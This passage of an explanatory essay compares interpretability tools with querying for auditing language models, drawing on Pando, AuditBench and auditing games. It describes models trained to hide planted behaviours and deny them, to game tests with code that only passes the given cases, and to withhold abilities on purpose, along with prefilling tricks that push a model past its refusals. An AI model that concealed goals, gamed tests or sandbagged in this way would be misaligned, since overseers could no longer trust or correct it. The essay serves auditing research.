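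- Asking for reasons means starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then letting it continue.
- Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching is a refined version that changes how the calculation runs back through the network.
- The logit lens turns activations partway through the network into words, using the step that normally produces the network's output.
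- Sparse autoencoders supply labelled features, as in the CHIVE experiment.
- Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another on the way to the answer.

| Information | No reasons given | Real reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking for reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
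| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Asking the models worked best when their answers were truthful and did slightly worse than using no method when they weren't. When the models' reasons were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods added about three to five points. The other inspection tools didn't reliably improve results in any column.

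The column without reasons is closest to studying a world model, which usually can't explain itself. There, relevance patching helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. It raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule, which penalises both missing and wrong fields, by 16.8 points. Knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the thresholds, and ten examples can reach at most ten of the 16 endings in a tree with four fields. On these trees every method scored only about 57–61%. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about ten points, when there were three answers instead of ten.

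A simple program did nearly as well without access to the model's internals. It used the fact that the rules were decision trees, sampled trees that fitted the ten answers, and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1% without reasons and 78.5% with misleading ones, about the same as plain gradients. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as using gradients, though someone studying an unfamiliar model would rarely know that form.

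The investigators also couldn't choose their ten inputs. A person querying the car model would probably change one field at a time and see when the decision flips. Zhong and colleagues leave this kind of querying to future work. The gains in Pando are over a questioner who couldn't choose inputs, and one who chose them well might have closed some of the gap.

### A limit on what internal access can add

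Zhong and colleagues also prove how much an inspection tool could improve predictions at best. Let $D$ be the record of questions and answers, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, as well as $X$. Then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

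The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the new answer for someone who already has everything else.

The difference can't be negative because a predictor can ignore the tool. It also has an upper limit. The best predictor always picks the more probable answer, so the tool can raise its accuracy only by changing the probabilities, and by no more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average change based on how much information the tool supplies. A tool that supplies 0.02 nats of information (about 0.03 bits) can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

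An inspection tool may supply information but raise accuracy only slightly or not at all. Suppose the answers so far make "yes" 70% likely, and the tool is equally likely to move this to 85% or 55%. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so it is still right 70% of the time.

For the three-press lamp, the bound falls to zero once the record and the assumptions behind it determine the rule. After that, learning that Model B has six internal states can't improve anyone's predictions. The same holds for any deterministic model once someone has enough answers to work out the rest. Internal access can help a predictor only while the answers leave some of the model's behaviour undetermined, as with ten answers about a four-field tree or ordinary testing of Model C.

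The bound applies to ideal predictors. A real investigator may overlook something the answers already imply, and a tool could help them notice it. They may also misread the tool and do worse.

### Why most of Pando's tools failed

A tool might fail because its output contains nothing useful or because the investigator can't use it. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues skipped the investigator and turned each tool's output into importance scores for the five car fields that have only two possible values, such as new or used. They did this for 80 models, then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was being scored, and how much more came from whether the hidden rule used that field.

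| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 33% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly showed that the input mentioned a brand or a colour, which anyone could see by reading it. It showed little about whether the brand affected the decision. A probe that reads odd or even from Model B has the same weakness. The gradient-selected autoencoder features avoided repeating what was obvious from the input, but they still contained almost nothing about the rule.

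Gradients did better because they measure an effect on the decision. A plain gradient describes how the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the input changed slightly, so someone who could enter slightly altered input vectors and read exact scores could measure it without seeing the weights. Plain gradients therefore helped by giving a more detailed view of the model's responses than ten yes-or-no answers do, not by explaining the steps between input and answer. Relevance patching depends more on the internals because it alters the calculation inside the network.

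### AuditBench: finding an unknown habit

Pando's investigators knew they were looking for a rule about ten fields, but in a real investigation nobody says what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

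They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess, either mildly, using only examples of good concealment, or more strongly, by also penalising confessions. Combining these methods gives four versions of each behaviour.

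The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in 13 set-ups. It could chat with the target in all of them, and in most it also had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each set-up.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
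| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used queries. The first, text completion, has the model continue plain text outside any conversation. The second has the model write what the user would say next. In the third, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply, which can push it past a refusal. When the investigator used these techniques unaided, it succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, no better than with plain chat. It did better when a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. Access was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from asking more and better questions.

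The inspection results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Three of the five inspection tools were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle like the one in the CHIVE experiment. The other two steered the target by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

| How the target learned | Average with inspection tools, against plain chat |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment training | 46.9% against 40.2% |
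| Conversations, milder concealment training | About 34% for both |
| Documents, stronger concealment training | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations, stronger concealment training | 3.8 points lower |

Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful inspection tools. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of target. Even where inspection did best, the query tools with a helper did better. Text completion, for example, found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first row.

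That figure may not apply to other models, because a model trained on documents describing its own behaviour may simply write more such documents when given plain text to continue. On models trained with conversations and stronger concealment, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The large advantage for querying therefore comes mainly from models trained on documents about themselves.

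The model that praised only Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary questions rarely revealed this behaviour, and no inspection tool helped. The best queries had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

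In effect, the model had supplied its own trigger, which it could do because a language model learns to predict both sides of a conversation. Model C predicts only the lamp, not the button presses, so nobody could get it to produce its special opening this way. A world model that also predicts what people will do might be made to reveal its trigger.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

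Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three likely causes.

Investigators often left a tool unused. They never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Tools could also distract them. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads. Investigators who read the summaries of automated test conversations put about a third as many questions of their own to the target.

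The remaining cause was that investigators failed to turn clues into correct guesses. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were close to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Investigators also misread evidence from querying. Summaries accurately described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

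The poor results in Pando and AuditBench seem to have different causes. In Pando, most of the tools' outputs contained little information about the rule. In AuditBench, some outputs contained enough information that a better investigator might have succeeded with them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable.

### Contests in which inspection helped

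The best-known success for inspection came from human teams in a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it, and three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found active.

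The sparse autoencoder was one of several techniques used in the game, so the result shows that inspection can contribute to a successful investigation but not how much it contributed. The same work introduced a query technique in which the model writes the user's messages. In another game from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, querying was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such a model withholds an ability, so its answers can look like those of a weaker model.

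A clearer win comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared each trained model with the original it came from:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the trained model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences.
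3. Translate the average differences into words, and also add them to the trained model's activations while it writes.

One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers amplified the difference, a joke about a barista became one about cat coffee. Across 33 models, an investigator that had such results and could also query both models was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as investigators that could only query the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

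This kind of inspection needs the original model as well as the trained one. The developer of a world model could use it to check what further training had changed, but it wouldn't help with a model trained from scratch.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had a more mixed result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use secret information while denying that they had it. One model's secret was whether the user was male or female, another followed instructions in a simple code, and a third gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

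Writing the start of the model's reply, or having it write the user's next message, revealed the secret over 90% of the time for the first two models when the prompts asked for it directly. In the October 2025 version, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did best on the secret word. The word "gold" could appear clearly in the model's activations while the model was refusing to answer. This lead was fragile because training had suppressed that particular English word in the model's output, and the query methods did notably better with prompts that asked for it in another language.

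The inspection tools also failed because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves nothing about the secret in the activations to read. Inspection of this kind depends on good queries, because someone has to find an input on which the model uses the relevant information. The same would apply to Model C, whose activations show nothing special after an opening that differs from the trigger at the first step.

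### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A behaviour that researchers add to a finished model with brief extra training may differ from one that develops over the whole of training. Minder and colleagues raise this concern about their own successful results. They suspect that their models had overfitted to a narrow subject, and they found that mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces.

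Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by teaching small models the same three harmless habits in seven different ways. One habit was treating false facts about baking cakes as true. They adjusted the training so that the models taught a given habit showed it about equally often, but inspection still worked much better on some than on others. Habits mixed into a model's original training were often harder to find than habits added afterwards. They were usually much harder still to find in a second model that had learned them from the first model's replies. A tool's score on a planted behaviour can therefore depend as much on how the behaviour was planted as on the tool.

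Zhong and colleagues defend their artificial rules differently. Pando's results are mostly negative, and the team argues that tools which struggle on a simple rule with named fields are unlikely to solve harder, real cases. This assumes that the artificial models are easier to inspect in every respect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found reasons to doubt that in *How to train your model organism*. The Pando models they tested had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation, and the models' written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's.

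Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of its failure in Pando, but the correlation doesn't establish that the logit lens would have beaten the ten answers on undamaged models.

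Narrow training can leave obvious traces that make inspection look more effective than it is, but it can also damage a model in ways that hide what a tool would normally find. Because the two objections imply errors in opposite directions, raising or lowering all the inspection scores would not correct for them.

Some planted behaviours are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from *AuditBench*'s second set, which is based on Qwen3-14B, before using them as a test. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did. Missing a behaviour that a model seldom shows does not necessarily mean the investigator did badly.

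CHIVE instead studied behaviours that nobody had planted, and found that tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### Whether better tools would change the result

Inspection tools are also new, so their failures may be temporary, and Sheshadri and colleagues partly agree. They had to add several stages of filtering because the raw output of their sparse autoencoder and activation oracle was too long and noisy to use, and they expect further work to improve the results. The query tools needed similar help, since they were no better than chat until a helper model wrote the inputs.

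Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how much Pando's investigator could be improved. They had an AI research agent redesign it 78 times, which took about 25 hours and cost about $600. The best version combined relevance patching with the model's stated reasons and a program that proposed candidate rules. It predicted 82.7% of decisions on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. More than 45 attempts produced no improvement, including some with sparse autoencoder features and attention weights.

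This is fair evidence that rearranging existing tools won't help much on Pando, but weak evidence about tools that don't exist yet. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may need substantially new methods, and suggest tools that examine how a network computes its answer instead of what its activations represent.

### Recovering a behaviour without its mechanism

All of these comparisons score investigators on what they find out about a model's behaviour or knowledge. Pando's investigators predict decisions, AuditBench's describe a habit, and those of Cywiński and colleagues guess a fact. Querying has an advantage at these tasks because it observes what is being scored. An inspection tool is useful only if it finds something the investigator's questions missed, whether because the query budget was small, the model's answers concealed it or the trigger was rare.

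None of the scores requires the investigator to recover a mechanism. Zhong and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their models store their rules as decision trees. The known answer in Pando is the rule a model follows, so an investigator who described that rule correctly would get full marks regardless of how the model computes it. The score for naming the right fields comes closer to testing knowledge of the internals, but it still tests only which fields affect the model's answers.

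As with the general-agents theorem, success in these comparisons doesn't show how the model computes its answers. Poor results for inspection in them are therefore good evidence that current tools add little to well-chosen questions for predicting a model or describing its tendencies, but hardly evidence about whether inspection can explain how the model works.

A contest to identify a model's mechanism would need pairs of models that give the same answers through different internal steps, and the researchers would have to know those steps. Models A and B would be such a pair. An investigator limited to queries could only guess which was which, but one who could read the models' states could tell after three presses.
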